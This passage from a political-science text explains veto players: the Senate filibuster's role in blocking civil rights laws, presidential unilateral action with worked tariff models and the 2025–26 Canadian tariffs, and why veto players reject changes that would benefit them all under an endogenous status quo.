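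This test gives better evidence than the others that a process with many hurdles favours moderation, because it measures the position of the proposals themselves. But it measures them against the middle of Congress, which may be far from the middle of the public. It also compares bills that faced the same hurdles, so it cannot show what the same legislators would have passed with fewer vetoes. The sample includes a policy only if someone has written a bill to change it, so it may miss old policies that legislators have given up trying to change.

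## The Senate filibuster and racial segregation

Racial segregation in the southern United States is a well-documented case of a veto helping to keep an extreme policy in force. From the late nineteenth century, southern states separated black and white people by law and kept most black citizens from voting. Members of Congress proposed federal laws against these practices for decades, but southern senators and their allies used the filibuster to block or weaken them until 1964. The filibuster lets a minority of senators stop a bill by refusing to end debate on it.

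### How unlimited debate became a veto

The Constitution does not mention the filibuster. In *The history of the filibuster*, her testimony to a Senate committee, the political scientist Sarah Binder traces it to a mistake. In 1789 the House and the Senate both had a rule called the previous question motion, which neither yet used to cut off debate. In 1805 Vice President Aaron Burr advised the Senate to tidy its rule book and drop the motion, which it did in 1806. The House kept the motion and in 1811 began using it to let a majority force a vote. The Senate no longer had the motion to adapt in this way, so a senator could prevent a vote by continuing to talk. Binder dates the first real filibuster to 1837. When Senate leaders later tried to restore the motion, opponents usually defeated them by filibustering or threatening to.

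In 2021 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said that the filibuster had no racial history at all. His office later explained that he meant its origins. That narrower claim is correct, as Binder acknowledged in an article for the political science site Good Authority, since neither slavery nor civil rights drove the decision of 1806. But people can later use a rule to protect things unrelated to the reason it was adopted. Binder notes that the leading filibusterers of the nineteenth century were defenders of slavery, headed by John C. Calhoun of South Carolina.

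Until 1917 the Senate had no way to end a debate by vote. That year, Republican senators filibustered President Woodrow Wilson's plan to arm merchant ships against German attack, and angry members of the public burned senators in effigy. The Senate then created cloture, a procedure for ending debate. Five of the six Democrats on the committee that negotiated the rule wanted to let a simple majority end debate. They settled for two thirds, and in return their opponents promised not to obstruct the new rule, which passed by 76 votes to 3.

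The Senate has since changed the threshold three times, according to Gregory Wawro's *The Filibuster and Filibuster Reform in the U.S. Senate, 1917–1975* (2010).

| From | Votes needed to end debate on a bill |
|---|---|
| 1806 | No vote could end it |
| 1917 | Two thirds of senators voting |
| 1949 | Two thirds of all senators |
| 1959 | Two thirds of senators voting |
| 1975 | Three fifths of all senators |

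When the threshold is a share of all senators, an absent senator has the same effect as one who votes to continue the debate.

### The rule in 2026

The three-fifths threshold, 60 votes in today's Senate, was still in force in December 2026. Any 41 senators can block most bills, and they no longer have to hold the floor because an objection is enough (Mesa 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, opponents can filibuster most bills twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. In Krehbiel's model, the filibuster pivot is now the 41st senator, counting from the end of the row that opposes the bill.

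Bills on taxes and spending can bypass the filibuster and pass by simple majority through budget reconciliation, which strictly limits what they can contain. Democrats removed the 60-vote requirement for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans removed it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) describes how a majority also gave itself the power in September 2025 to confirm many executive nominees in a single vote.

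The majority made all of these changes to nominations through what senators call the nuclear option, which leaves the written rule unchanged. The presiding officer rules that ending debate requires a three-fifths vote, and a simple majority then votes to overturn that ruling, which sets a new precedent.

A majority could end the 60-vote requirement for bills in the same way. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, enough to do this but four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?* (Greene, 2026) reports that they are divided over whether to change the rule. Chuck Schumer, whom they re-elected as leader on 1 December, said they would discuss it "at great length", according to The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised*. The filibuster is therefore less secure than the president's veto, which the Constitution guarantees.

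### Bills that died

The federal elections bill of 1890–91 aimed to protect the political rights of black southerners. It died in a Senate filibuster because senators at the time had no way to end debate by a vote. Gregory Koger, a political scientist interviewed in *The history of the filibuster as 'Jim Crow relic'* (Jacobson 2020), calls the bill the "last gasp" of Republican efforts for those rights. Republicans met fiercer opposition in the South than they had expected and found little interest in civil rights in the North. Congress then largely dropped the subject for a generation.

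The filibuster returned with the campaign against lynching, the murder of accused or merely disliked people by mobs. The political scientists Jeffery Jenkins and Justin Peck, also writing for Good Authority, cite Tuskegee University's estimate that mobs lynched 4,723 people between 1882 and 1968, more than 70 percent of them black. Local authorities seldom acted. In early 1938 TIME (1938) reported that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had found that 99.4 percent of lynchings led to no arrests, indictments or convictions. Campaigners wanted a federal law because state governments would not enforce their own.

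Leonidas Dyer, a Republican congressman from St. Louis, proposed to let the federal government prosecute members of lynch mobs and fine counties that failed to prevent lynchings. The House passed his bill on 26 January 1922. The History News Network's *For 100 Years, the Filibuster has been Used to Deny Black Rights* records that the Senate Judiciary Committee also supported the bill and that President Warren Harding gave it lukewarm support. Southern Democrats filibustered it, and Senate Republicans, running out of time, moved on to other legislation.

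Another filibuster killed the Costigan-Wagner anti-lynching bill in 1935. President Franklin Roosevelt had declined to back it. According to Becky Little's history of such filibusters, he said southern Democrats would retaliate by blocking his economic programme with filibusters. Little doubts that this threat explains his choice, since senators were already filibustering parts of the programme.

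In 1937 the House again passed an anti-lynching bill, and the Senate took up a similar one, the Wagner-Van Nuys bill. Under the Senate bill, a sheriff who failed to protect a prisoner from a mob could face a fine of $5,000, five years in prison or both, and the county could owe the victim's family up to $10,000. Southern senators obstructed the bill for about 30 days in 1937 and 1938. Tom Connally of Texas, who organized the filibuster, said he could continue until Christmas, and the bill's supporters eventually gave up. The House passed a third bill in 1940, but a filibuster stopped it too.

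Southern senators used the same tactic to protect other parts of the system. Several southern states charged a poll tax, a fee for voting that kept many poor people from casting a ballot. Little's list of filibustered bills includes a 1942 attempt to ban these taxes. In 1946, southern senators used a filibuster to defeat a bill against employment discrimination. *Keeping America a White Man's Country* (Tokarz, 2019) examines this filibuster, among others, in detail.

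### The laws that passed

A filibuster can change a bill without blocking it. Wawro's main example is the Civil Rights Act of 1957, whose supporters had to accept substantial changes to get it to a final vote. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina still spoke against the compromise for 24 hours and 18 minutes, but he could not stop it alone. The political scientist Steven Smith told Jacobson that the civil rights laws of the 1950s were weak and that no such law had "real teeth" until 1964. In veto-player terms, the bill's supporters moved it towards the status quo until enough opponents would let it pass.

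The bill that became the Civil Rights Act reached the Senate floor on 26 March 1964. According to the U.S. Senate's *The Senate and Civil Rights*, President Lyndon Johnson wanted all-night sessions to exhaust the southern senators, a tactic he had used as majority leader in 1960. Majority Leader Mike Mansfield refused. He thought all-night sessions would make a spectacle of the Senate, and hoped a long debate would persuade undecided senators and lead opponents to accept the result.

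The opponents held out for 60 working days. The bill's supporters then won 71 votes to end the debate, four more than two thirds of the Senate, with 27 of them from Republicans. The Senate had never before voted to break a filibuster against a civil rights bill. It passed the bill on 19 June. Congress then passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and a law against housing discrimination in 1968.

The cloture threshold was the same in 1964 as in 1938, so a rule change cannot explain the different outcome. More senators from outside the South were willing to vote for cloture in 1964. Tokarz attributes much of this increase to how the bill's supporters built their case and gave southern senators ample time to answer it. The Senate also debated the bill in front of a national audience, after years of civil rights campaigning.

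A federal law against lynching took far longer. George White, then the only black member of Congress, introduced the first bill in 1900, and Jenkins and Peck count more than 240 after it. The Senate passed one unanimously in 2018, but the House did not take it up before the session ended. The House passed a bill by 410 votes to 4 in February 2020, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that its wording could classify a minor assault as lynching. He co-sponsored a revised version, which passed the House by 422 votes to 3 and the Senate unanimously in 2022.

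Filibusters don't account for all of that delay. The House passed only three anti-lynching bills before 2020, so most of the 240 never got far enough to be filibustered, though some may have stalled because legislators expected a filibuster. Unlike the filibusters of the 1930s, Paul's objection in 2020 blocked only a shortcut that requires every senator's consent. The Senate could still have brought up the bill in the ordinary way, though that would have taken floor time. By then, the authorities were also much more willing to enforce the murder laws that already covered lynching.

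### Binder and Smith's count

Individual cases cannot show how often the filibuster changes what Congress does. For their book *Politics or Principle?* (1997), Binder and Smith looked for measures that a filibuster had killed between 1917 and 1994. They counted a measure only if it died after debate on the Senate floor and there was evidence that the president and majorities of the House and Senate supported it. Such measures would probably have passed if a simple majority could have ended debate.

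They found 30 measures killed by the filibuster. Half concerned civil rights, including measures to investigate and prosecute lynching, ban poll taxes and prohibit racial discrimination in the sale and rental of housing. According to Wawro, sixteen of the 30 died by 1975, leaving fourteen for the last nineteen years of the study. The filibuster therefore killed measures more often after the major civil rights battles, when senators had begun to use it routinely against many kinds of bill.

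Binder and Smith identified 40 filibusters between 1837 and 1917, before the Senate adopted cloture. At least ten concerned race, including filibusters over the admission of California and Kansas as states and over the voting rights of black southerners after the Civil War. These figures count attempts to obstruct, whether or not they succeeded, so they are not directly comparable with the 30 measures that filibusters killed. Senators also filibustered over trade, money and foreign affairs, but race was the main subject of the measures killed in the twentieth century.

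The count of thirty measures in 77 years understates the filibuster's effect. It leaves out bills that passed in a weaker form, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1957, bills that leaders never brought to the floor because they expected a filibuster, and laws that passed only after years of delay. Although the number of laws affected was small, the effect was considerable because a handful of bills concerned whether millions of people could vote and whether anyone would prosecute their murderers.

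### People without a veto

Hubert Humphrey, the Minnesota senator who managed the 1964 bill, showed the Senate what the status quo meant in practice by comparing a travel guide for people with pets to one for black travellers. In Columbus, Georgia, he found six places to stay that accepted dogs and none that accepted black guests. In Charleston, South Carolina, the numbers were ten and zero.

The people the hotels turned away had almost no influence over the senators who blocked the bill. Koger points out that once southern states had stacked their election rules in favour of white citizens, few southern politicians depended on black votes. A bill to restore black voting rights therefore had to get past senators who owed their seats to disenfranchisement and used their veto to protect it.

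The second chamber, which Madison had valued as a safeguard against oppression, protected an oppressive policy already in force in the states. Although the southern senators negotiated and made their arguments more moderate, segregation itself did not become more moderate. Tokarz shows that their leader, Richard Russell of Georgia, taught them to replace open racism with arguments about the Constitution and federal power.

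Tokarz counts eighteen senators in the southern bloc, well short of the third of the Senate that a veto required. The bloc therefore always needed help from senators from outside the South. Some of them disliked ending debate on principle, some disliked federal power, and some were concerned about other bills. Their help kept segregation inside the Senate's gridlock interval.

How far segregation lay from the middle of the people affected depends on how one counts them. Black Americans were a minority of the national population, so the median American was white, and many white northerners cared little about segregation. If every citizen counts equally and only the median matters, the policy was less extreme than its victims found it. But this gives a northerner who never encountered segregation the same weight as a family that could not find a hotel, a school or a polling place. For those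 who had to live under it and could not vote against it, segregation was close to the worst policy on offer. On lynching, even a national count favours change, since the House passed anti-lynching bills three times, although southern states held seats based on black residents whom they kept from voting.

### Whether the majorities were real

Binder and Smith's count is reliable only if they could identify majorities correctly. Wawro thinks it is difficult to know whether civil rights bills had committed majorities before the 1960s, and the 1938 fight over the Wagner-Van Nuys bill illustrates the difficulty. Walter White, the secretary of the NAACP, claimed 73 votes for the bill, and TIME reported that neutral observers accepted the figure. Ending the debate required only 64 votes, but the filibuster continued because some senators who said they would vote for the bill were unwilling to vote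 to end the debate.

Their reasons varied. Charles McNary, the Republican leader, would not support cloture or night sessions while the deadlock was embarrassing the Democratic leadership. George Norris, a veteran liberal, feared that a long and bitter fight would do too much harm when other important legislation was waiting. Some of the 73 supporters might also have backed away if the bill had been about to pass, since a senator who expects a bill to die can promise to vote for it without having to keep the promise.

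Senators were also reluctant to use cloture. Between 1927 and 1962 they voted on it fourteen times, and it failed every time. But majorities could pass other contested laws without it by waiting until their opponents tired. The Fordney-McCumber tariff of 1922 passed this way with less than two thirds of the vote, a few months before the Dyer bill died. Wawro concludes that such a majority could generally win if it felt more strongly than the minority.

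The minority usually felt more strongly about civil rights than the majority did. Northern senators had relatively few black constituents, and Koger notes that they did not retaliate by holding up bills that southerners wanted. An exception came in 1937, when supporters of the anti-lynching bill threatened to obstruct the Senate's adjournment until its leader promised them a debate. They got the debate, but the bill did not pass.

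The filibuster and the indifference of many northern politicians therefore together helped segregation survive. Under majority rule, a mildly sympathetic senator could have helped pass a civil rights law just by voting for it, but during a filibuster the same senator also had to give up weeks of the Senate's time and risk other bills. Despite his doubts about particular majorities, Wawro finds Binder and Smith's argument convincing that meaningful reform would have come earlier without the supermajority requirement.

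### Why the Senate kept the rule

A majority that wanted civil rights laws could also have tried to change the cloture rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975* (2016) explains that a simple majority can amend the rules, but two thirds must first agree to end debate on the amendment. Changing the rules was harder still between 1949 and 1959, when no vote of any size could end debate on a motion to take up a rule change.

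Reformers tried to get round this by arguing that the Senate was not bound by its old rules at the start of a new Congress and could adopt new ones by simple majority. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico proposed this in 1953 and lost by 70 to 21. He lost again in 1957, by 55 to 38, and in 1959, by 60 to 36. In 1969 Humphrey, by then vice president, ruled that a simple majority could end debate on a rule change at the start of a Congress. The Senate voted 51 to 47 to end debate, then voted 53 to 45 to overturn his ruling. In 1975 the Senate accepted the reformers' argument by 51 to 42, but it reversed itself within a week and then adopted the three-fifths rule as a compromise.

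These votes show that in the 1950s most senators preferred to keep a supermajority rule, although they knew southern senators used it to block civil rights bills. This counts against the view that a frustrated majority had no way to change the rule. It does not mean that most senators supported segregation, because the filibuster also gives each senator leverage on every other subject. A senator from a farming state, for example, might have valued it for reasons unrelated to race.

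The fight over the filibuster rule was partly a fight over civil rights. Binder and Smith examined one key vote from each of a dozen major attempts to change the Senate's debate rules between 1918 and 1994. In three quarters of these votes, senators' positions on civil rights influenced how they voted, even after allowing for other likely influences. The connection weakened after the Senate defeated the civil rights filibusters of the 1960s. This pattern is hard to explain if senators were voting only on the value of free debate.

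The public seems to have been more willing than the Senate to change the rule. In five Gallup polls between 1947 and 1964, more respondents favoured ending debate by simple majority than favoured keeping the two-thirds requirement. Wawro cautions that many respondents may have known little about Senate procedure. He also notes that polls in the 2000s found a majority for keeping a supermajority rule.

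### New laws and old ones

The filibuster obstructs change in every political direction, and people with very different politics have supported it. In the 1920s and 1930s, progressive senators used it against what they saw as gifts to big business. In 2026, President Donald Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster to pass the SAVE America Act, an elections bill, but their leader, John Thune, said he did not have the votes. Cole (2026), in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*, reports that former vice president Mike Pence praised Thune and believes the 60-vote threshold encourages consensus. Democratic senator John Fetterman once wanted to scrap the rule but now defends it.

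The history of segregation does not refute the general case for vetoes. A senator who fears what the next majority will do still has a reason to keep the filibuster, even though southern senators used it to block an anti-lynching bill in 1938. But the senator needs a separate argument to defend the laws already in force, because the filibuster also protects harmful ones.

The filibuster nearly prevented the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but now that the Act is law, the filibuster could protect it. If a majority of senators wanted to repeal the Act, 41 others could block the repeal by refusing to end debate.

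## How unilateral action sets the policy that vetoes then protect

Supporters of the Civil Rights Act had to overcome a filibuster before they could change the law, but some officials can change policy before others can object. An American president can do this with an executive order, an instruction to the government that needs no vote in Congress. To reverse the result, Congress usually has to pass a law, which faces the same hurdles as any other bill.

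*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell 1999) bases a theory of the presidency on this advantage. For decades, most scholars had followed Richard Neustadt, who argued in 1960 that presidents have little formal power and depend on their personal skill and prestige. Moe and Howell replied that presidents have always made law on their own. Their examples, which include freeing the slaves, interning Japanese Americans and desegregating the armed forces, suggest that presidents can use this power for very different ends.

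### Why it is easier to act than to reverse

The Constitution gives the president "executive power" without defining it, and Moe and Howell argue that presidents exploit the vagueness. A president runs the government day to day, so he can act quickly and without notice, and Congress must then respond to a policy already in force. A bill to reverse it must get through committees, both chambers and possibly a filibuster, while the president needs to stop it at only one of these points. If Congress passes the bill, he can veto it. Moe and Howell cite an estimate that Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

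Members of Congress also have little reason to defend its authority. Each answers to a state or district, so they tend to judge a president's order by what it does for their own voters. Members who like the new policy will defend it even if the president had no clear right to make it.

Howell developed the theory at book length in *Power without Persuasion* (2003). According to Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* (2024), Howell's model builds on Krehbiel's. Its predictions depend on the positions of the pivots and the status quo, and on how much discretion the president has.

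### A worked example

Suppose the line from −10 to 10 now measures tariffs, from the lowest anyone wants to the highest. The median legislator and the middle of the public are at 0. The filibuster pivots are at −3 and 3, and the veto-override pivots are at −4 and 4. The status quo is at −2, and the president is at 8.

Congress cannot move this policy, because it lies in the gridlock interval, which here runs from −3 to 4.

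The president then orders tariffs of 4. Most legislators would prefer 0, but he will veto any bill that lowers tariffs. The legislator whose preferred tariff is 4 already has what she wants, so she and everyone to her right vote to sustain the veto, and tariffs stay at 4.

The president would have done worse by ordering tariffs of 8, the level he likes best. The legislator who prefers 4 is equally far from 8 and 0, and in these examples an indifferent legislator votes yes. She would therefore help Congress override his veto and set tariffs at 0.

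| The president orders | The lowest tariff Congress can substitute | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | −2 |
| 2 | none | 2 |
| 4 | none | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a president at −8 then takes office. Congress could pass a law cutting tariffs from 4 to 2, which is as far as the senator at 3 will let it go. The new president can get much more by ordering −4, which the legislator at −4 and everyone to her left will protect. If presidents at 8 and −8 keep alternating, tariffs swing between 4 and −4 without Congress passing a law. Policy was 2 away from the middle of the public before the first order, and is always 4 away afterwards.

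The vetoes still restrain each president, since neither can keep the policy he likes best. Moe and Howell's model shares this feature, and they conclude that a president who acts alone must accept "a measure of moderation". But the restraint weakens as reversal gets harder. If a simple majority could reverse an order and the president had no veto, no order could keep tariffs above 0. If the filibuster were the only obstacle to reversal, he could hold them at 3. With his veto as well, he can hold them at 4. If an override took three quarters of each chamber and the pivot were at 5, he could hold them at 5. Adding vetoes over new laws makes the policy Congress sets more stable, but it also lets a president who acts first protect a more extreme policy.

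Acting first can also limit a president's loss. Suppose tariffs start at 7. Without an order, Congress could cut them to 1, because the legislator at 4 would accept anything from 1 to 7. The president does better by ordering a cut to 4 himself. His order moves policy towards the middle but prevents Congress from moving it closer.

The example assumes that the president may set any tariff. If existing law lets him move it by no more than 3, he can raise it from −2 only to 1. The example also assumes Congress responds whenever enough members want to. Moe and Howell think such models overstate Congress's strength, because assembling a coalition takes time that members could spend on other bills. An order of 5 might therefore survive even though Congress has the votes to replace it.

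Congress is in a stronger position when an order needs new funding, because the president then needs Congress to act, and its failure to agree works against him. Moe and Howell therefore expect presidents to prefer actions that need no new money, such as telling agencies how to interpret a law. The same arithmetic would apply to a company or an AI system that could act before anyone approved.

### If Congress sees the order coming

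Legislators who expect an order setting tariffs at 4 know that blocking a bill will not keep them at −2. Foster (2020) argued in *Anticipating unilateralism* that the gridlock interval alone therefore cannot explain why Congress fails to legislate when a president is ready to act. In his model, a new president can withdraw an earlier order but needs Congress to change a law. This leads centrists to prefer a law, because it can keep policy at a compromise, while orders expose them to one extreme now and possibly the other later.

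In the tariff example, suppose the president at 8 has an even chance of losing the next election to the candidate at −8, and everyone cares equally about this term and the next. If the president acts alone, tariffs will be 4 in this term and either 4 or −4 in the next. Congress could instead pass a law setting them at 2.2. Neither president could change that level alone, and Congress would then be unable to change it either.

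| | Average distance from ideal point, with orders | With a law at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| President at 8 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Senator at −3 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Median legislator at 0 | 4 | 2.2 |

The law makes all three better off, and it would have enough votes to survive a filibuster. The threat of an order sometimes produces a law, as in 1942, when President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to control farm prices on his own authority and Congress passed the legislation he wanted.

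In Foster's examples, Congress more often fails to legislate and the president then issues an order. He suggests that members fear voters, donors or activists who would punish them for supporting a compromise, and so prefer to let the president take responsibility. If he is right, vetoes make the policy swings possible, but electoral pressure also helps cause them. A Congress that cared only about policy could often settle on a more moderate one.

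### When executive action lasts

In the example, the new president reverses his predecessor's order immediately. Some real policies follow this pattern, including the Mexico City policy, which denies federal funding to non-governmental organizations that facilitate or advocate access to abortion. The policy dates from Ronald Reagan's presidency. Since then, Democratic presidents have rescinded it and Republican presidents have reissued it.

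Foster (2024) examines why other executive actions survive a president who opposes them. He explains this partly by the strength of the groups that want the policy. A group strong enough to persuade Congress to pass a law can also defend it later, while a weak group has to settle for an order and may later lose it because the group is still weak. Laws could therefore outlast orders even if they were no harder to undo.

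An order can also change how strong interest groups are. In Foster's model, one group on the left and one on the right spend money to shift what politicians want. Suppose they start out equally strong, the status quo is 0, and a left-wing president orders −0.5, the furthest the law allows. The next president and Congress both want 1. If the order has not affected the groups, policy moves to 1. But if it has added one unit to the left-wing group's influence and taken one from its rival's, the new government behaves as if it wanted −1, and policy moves further left.

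Foster's main case is cannabis. In 2009 President Barack Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to make medical users and sellers a priority, although federal law still banned the drug. Colorado and Washington voted in 2012 to legalize recreational use. The department could have challenged their laws in court or sent in federal agents, but it issued a second memorandum that largely left the matter to the states. A legal industry grew, created jobs, paid hundreds of millions of dollars in taxes and started to lobby.

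In January 2018 Jeff Sessions, President Donald Trump's attorney general and an opponent of legalization, withdrew the memoranda. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalization in 2012, responded by blocking 20 nominations to the Justice Department over three months, until the administration promised to leave Colorado's industry alone. His obstruction protected a policy that Congress had never passed. Two years after Sessions withdrew the memoranda, the department had still not visibly resumed enforcement.

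The case fits Foster's explanation well, but public opinion was also moving towards legalization, partly because of what people saw in Colorado. Foster notes that a policy's persistence is easier to welcome when voters have learned from the policy than when an industry has used its new money to bypass them.

People can also come to depend on an executive action in ways that courts recognize. Obama's Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals programme (DACA) protected from deportation many immigrants whose parents had brought them to the United States as children. Trump tried to end DACA, but the Supreme Court stopped him in 2020. It held that his administration first had to properly weigh how far recipients had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degree courses, started businesses and bought homes.

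When a new president cannot reverse an order himself, vetoes in Congress can again protect it. Suppose tariffs stand at 4 and the president at −8 cannot withdraw the order that set them. The senator at 3 will let Congress cut them to 2 but no further. If the first president had stopped at 3, Congress could not have cut them at all. A president who wants a lasting change may therefore do better with a more moderate order.

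Research on real orders gives this idea some support. Foster reports Sharece Thrower's finding that presidents are less likely to rescind orders a predecessor issued while facing a Congress controlled by the other party. Thrower thinks a hostile Congress leads presidents to write more moderate orders, which give later presidents less reason to object. Foster suggests another possible explanation, that a president who cannot pass laws may choose to act on issues where an order will build its own support.

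### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Trump ordered a 25 percent tariff on imports from Canada. In August he raised it to 35 percent for goods outside the North American trade agreement, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US House backs bid to end Canadian tariffs* (2026). He had declared a national emergency over drug smuggling and claimed that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 let him impose tariffs in response.

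The Senate voted twice that year to block the Canadian tariffs, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. House Republican leaders prevented a vote for months. After their ban on such votes expired, the House voted 219 to 211 on 11 February 2026 to end the emergency, 68 votes short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. CBS News' *House votes to rescind Trump's Canada tariffs, with 6 Republicans joining Democrats* quotes the Speaker, Mike Johnson, explaining why the vote would not change Trump's policy: "He can veto these things if they come to him."

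A majority in each chamber had voted against the tariffs, and CBS News reported that polls consistently showed broad public disapproval. If Trump had needed Congress to approve the tariffs in advance, it would probably have refused. Because he had acted first, opponents needed two thirds of each chamber to remove them.

The courts ended the tariffs after Congress could not. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs, which stayed in force while the government appealed. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the 1977 law did not authorize them. Roll Call's *Supreme Court invalidates Trump's tariff regime* (2026) put the potential refunds at more than $130 billion, a figure that covers tariffs on many countries. The policy had lasted about a year without authority from Congress.

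Moe and Howell expected courts to support presidents most of the time, because presidents choose the judges and judges rely on the executive branch to enforce their rulings. But Moe and Howell also expected the Supreme Court to rule against actions that were highly unpopular with the public, Congress and opinion leaders. The tariff ruling fits that exception, but it is weak evidence for the theory because a ruling for Trump would have fitted the general expectation.

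Trump responded the same day by signing an order for a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world under a different law, which limited it to 150 days, according to WTOP's *Trump says he’s enacted a 10% global tariff by executive order* (2026). Only an act of Congress could extend it. *Messy tariffs send Capitol Hill scrambling* (Everett, 2026) reported that Democrats believed an extension would need 60 votes in the Senate and promised to block it. Deadlock in Congress had left the earlier tariffs in place under the emergency law, but it would cause the new tariff to expire.

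The time limit weakened Trump's position, but he still had other laws to try. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the new tariffs as a "five-month bridge" while the administration looked for those laws. *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat* (Kurtzleben, 2026) reported that the administration was using several by 25 July. Closing one legal route may not be enough to stop a president from acting first.

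### A test on individual policies

Cases like these show that the first-mover advantage can matter, but not that presidents generally behave as the theory predicts. *Presidents and the Status Quo* (Lowande 2021) tested the theory on individual policies between 1992 and 2016. Earlier studies had mostly counted the orders presidents issued, which gives little evidence of whether they acted on the policies where the theory predicts action.

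Lowande located existing policies by combining candidates' survey answers, which Richman had also used, with estimates of each candidate's ideology based on campaign contributions. He and his coders then compiled a list of 1,305 presidential actions from presidential directives, a congressional almanac and law reviews.

He found no support for the theory. Most of its errors were cases in which a president acted even though the theory predicted that Congress would constrain him. The equivalent in the tariff example is a president at 8 raising tariffs from 4, even though Congress could respond by cutting them below 4.

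Lowande gives two possible explanations, and both may be right. The first is that researchers still cannot locate policies accurately enough. For the mortgage tax deduction in 2009 and 2010, the margin of error in his estimate covers the entire ideological scale, though other estimates are much tighter and he gave the uncertain ones less weight. The second is that Congress constrains presidents less than the theory predicts.

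If Congress constrains presidents less than the theory predicts, the limits of −4 and 4 in the example are too narrow, and vetoes do even less to keep policy moderate. If the measurements are at fault, the theory could still be right, but there is too little evidence to rely on its precise predictions. Either way, the test gives no reason to doubt the simpler observation that Congress struggles to reverse a president who can veto its bills.

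Some orders may also change very little. In *Will Trump have unilateral power or just pretend he does?*, Grossmann describes Lowande's later finding that presidents often use orders to claim credit. Congress has little reason to resist an order that does nothing, which could explain some of the unexpected actions. It would also mean that policy swings less than a list of orders suggests.

### The public cost of acting alone

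Public disapproval could restrain presidents where Congress does not. In *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), Reeves and Rogowski ran three nationally representative survey experiments about hypothetical presidential candidates. They randomly varied whether a candidate was described as achieving a policy through legislation or by acting alone. Respondents reacted more negatively when the candidate acted alone.

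A president who cannot get legislation through gridlock can either act alone or accept the status quo. In *Unilateral Inaction*, Reeves and Rogowski (2022) compared how people reacted to these two options across three policy areas. People still reacted negatively to unilateral action, even if they shared the president's views on the policy.

This is a real objection to the worked example, in which the president loses nothing by issuing orders. If disapproval matters enough to him, he may leave tariffs at −2 or choose a smaller increase. But the surveys measure what people think of a president, and he may accept some disapproval to get a policy he badly wants. Trump kept the Canadian tariffs through a year of unfavourable polls. If people object mainly to the method, disapproval would also discourage good orders as much as bad ones. A president who dropped an order ending an unjust policy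 would leave that policy in force.

In *Public responses to unilateral policymaking*, Goehring and Lowande argue that voters find it hard to learn whether an executive action has worked. Presidents may therefore issue orders they never intend to carry out fully, and the public's influence over presidents could leave citizens worse off.

Elections might do better than general disapproval if voters judge the policy itself. *Energy Versus Safety* (Noble 2021) models a president and a legislator who each either share the typical voter's preferences or have the opposite ones. When the two deadlock, the voter cannot tell which of them is to blame. If the president can act alone, his choice reveals what he wants, and the voter can re-elect or remove him. Noble found that voters can be better off when presidents have this power, sometimes even when the legislator is more likely than the president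 to share their views.

That result depends on the president wanting another term. No election follows the model's final period, so a president who disagrees with the voter follows his own preference. American presidents are in that position throughout their second term, and Trump was in his second term when he ordered the Canadian tariffs.

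## Why veto players refuse changes that would benefit them all

Veto players sometimes reject a change that would make all of them better off. They may fear that they could never reverse it, or suspect that the proposer chose it at their expense. The models so far rule this out by assuming that veto players replace a policy whenever all of them prefer some alternative. Under that assumption, a policy that every veto player dislikes could not last.

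### Fear of the next default

Most laws stay in force until someone changes them, so each decision becomes the default for the next one. Economists call this an endogenous status quo. A veto player therefore has to consider both what a new policy will do now and how hard it will be to undo later.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, show that this concern makes players disagree more often than their preferences alone would. Their 2011 working paper of the same title illustrates this with a public budget. Both parties may want higher spending in a recession to revive the economy and lower spending in a boom to control the debt, but they disagree in normal times. Conservatives may therefore refuse to raise spending in a recession because they expect progressives to veto a later cut, and progressives may refuse to cut it in a boom because they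 expect conservatives to veto a later increase.

Suppose half of all years are normal, a quarter are recessions and a quarter are booms, in random order. The table gives each party's gain in a single year from high spending instead of low. A negative number means the party prefers low spending that year.

| | Recession | Normal year | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive party | 8 | 4 | −6 |
| Conservative party | 3 | −4 | −8 |

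Both parties must agree to any change, and both care as much about future years as about this one. Spending is low when a recession arrives. If the conservatives agree to raise it, they gain 3 this year, but high spending becomes the default. If they expect both parties to vote on each year's merits from then on, the default will matter only in the normal years that follow, when the parties disagree. Those years end with the next recession or boom, when the parties will agree on spending again. On average there is one such normal year, and the conservatives would lose 4 in it, so they refuse the increase.

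Suppose spending is high when a boom arrives. The progressives would gain 6 this year from a cut. If they expected the conservatives to restore high spending in the next recession, their later losses would average only 4, and they would agree to the cut. But they know the conservatives will refuse to restore it. If the progressives block the cut until the next boom, they can expect high spending for two more normal years and one recession, which is worth 16 to them, so they refuse too.

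The conservatives then have even more reason to refuse, since the progressives would never let them reverse an increase. Spending stays permanently at its initial level. Both parties would gain from an increase that lasted only as long as the recession, but they cannot rely on each other to end it.

### The voting cutoff

In Dziuda and Loeper's model, preferences vary continuously instead of falling into three kinds of year. Two players choose between policies L and R in every period, and both must agree to switch. A player gets a benefit of θ from R and −θ from L, and θ changes from period to period. If she cared only about the present, she would vote for R whenever θ was above zero.

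But her vote also affects the next default. Let V(L) and V(R) be the future benefits she expects if the next default is L or R. Let δ be her patience, the weight between 0 and 1 that she gives the next period relative to this one. She votes for R if

θ + δV(R) > −θ + δV(L).

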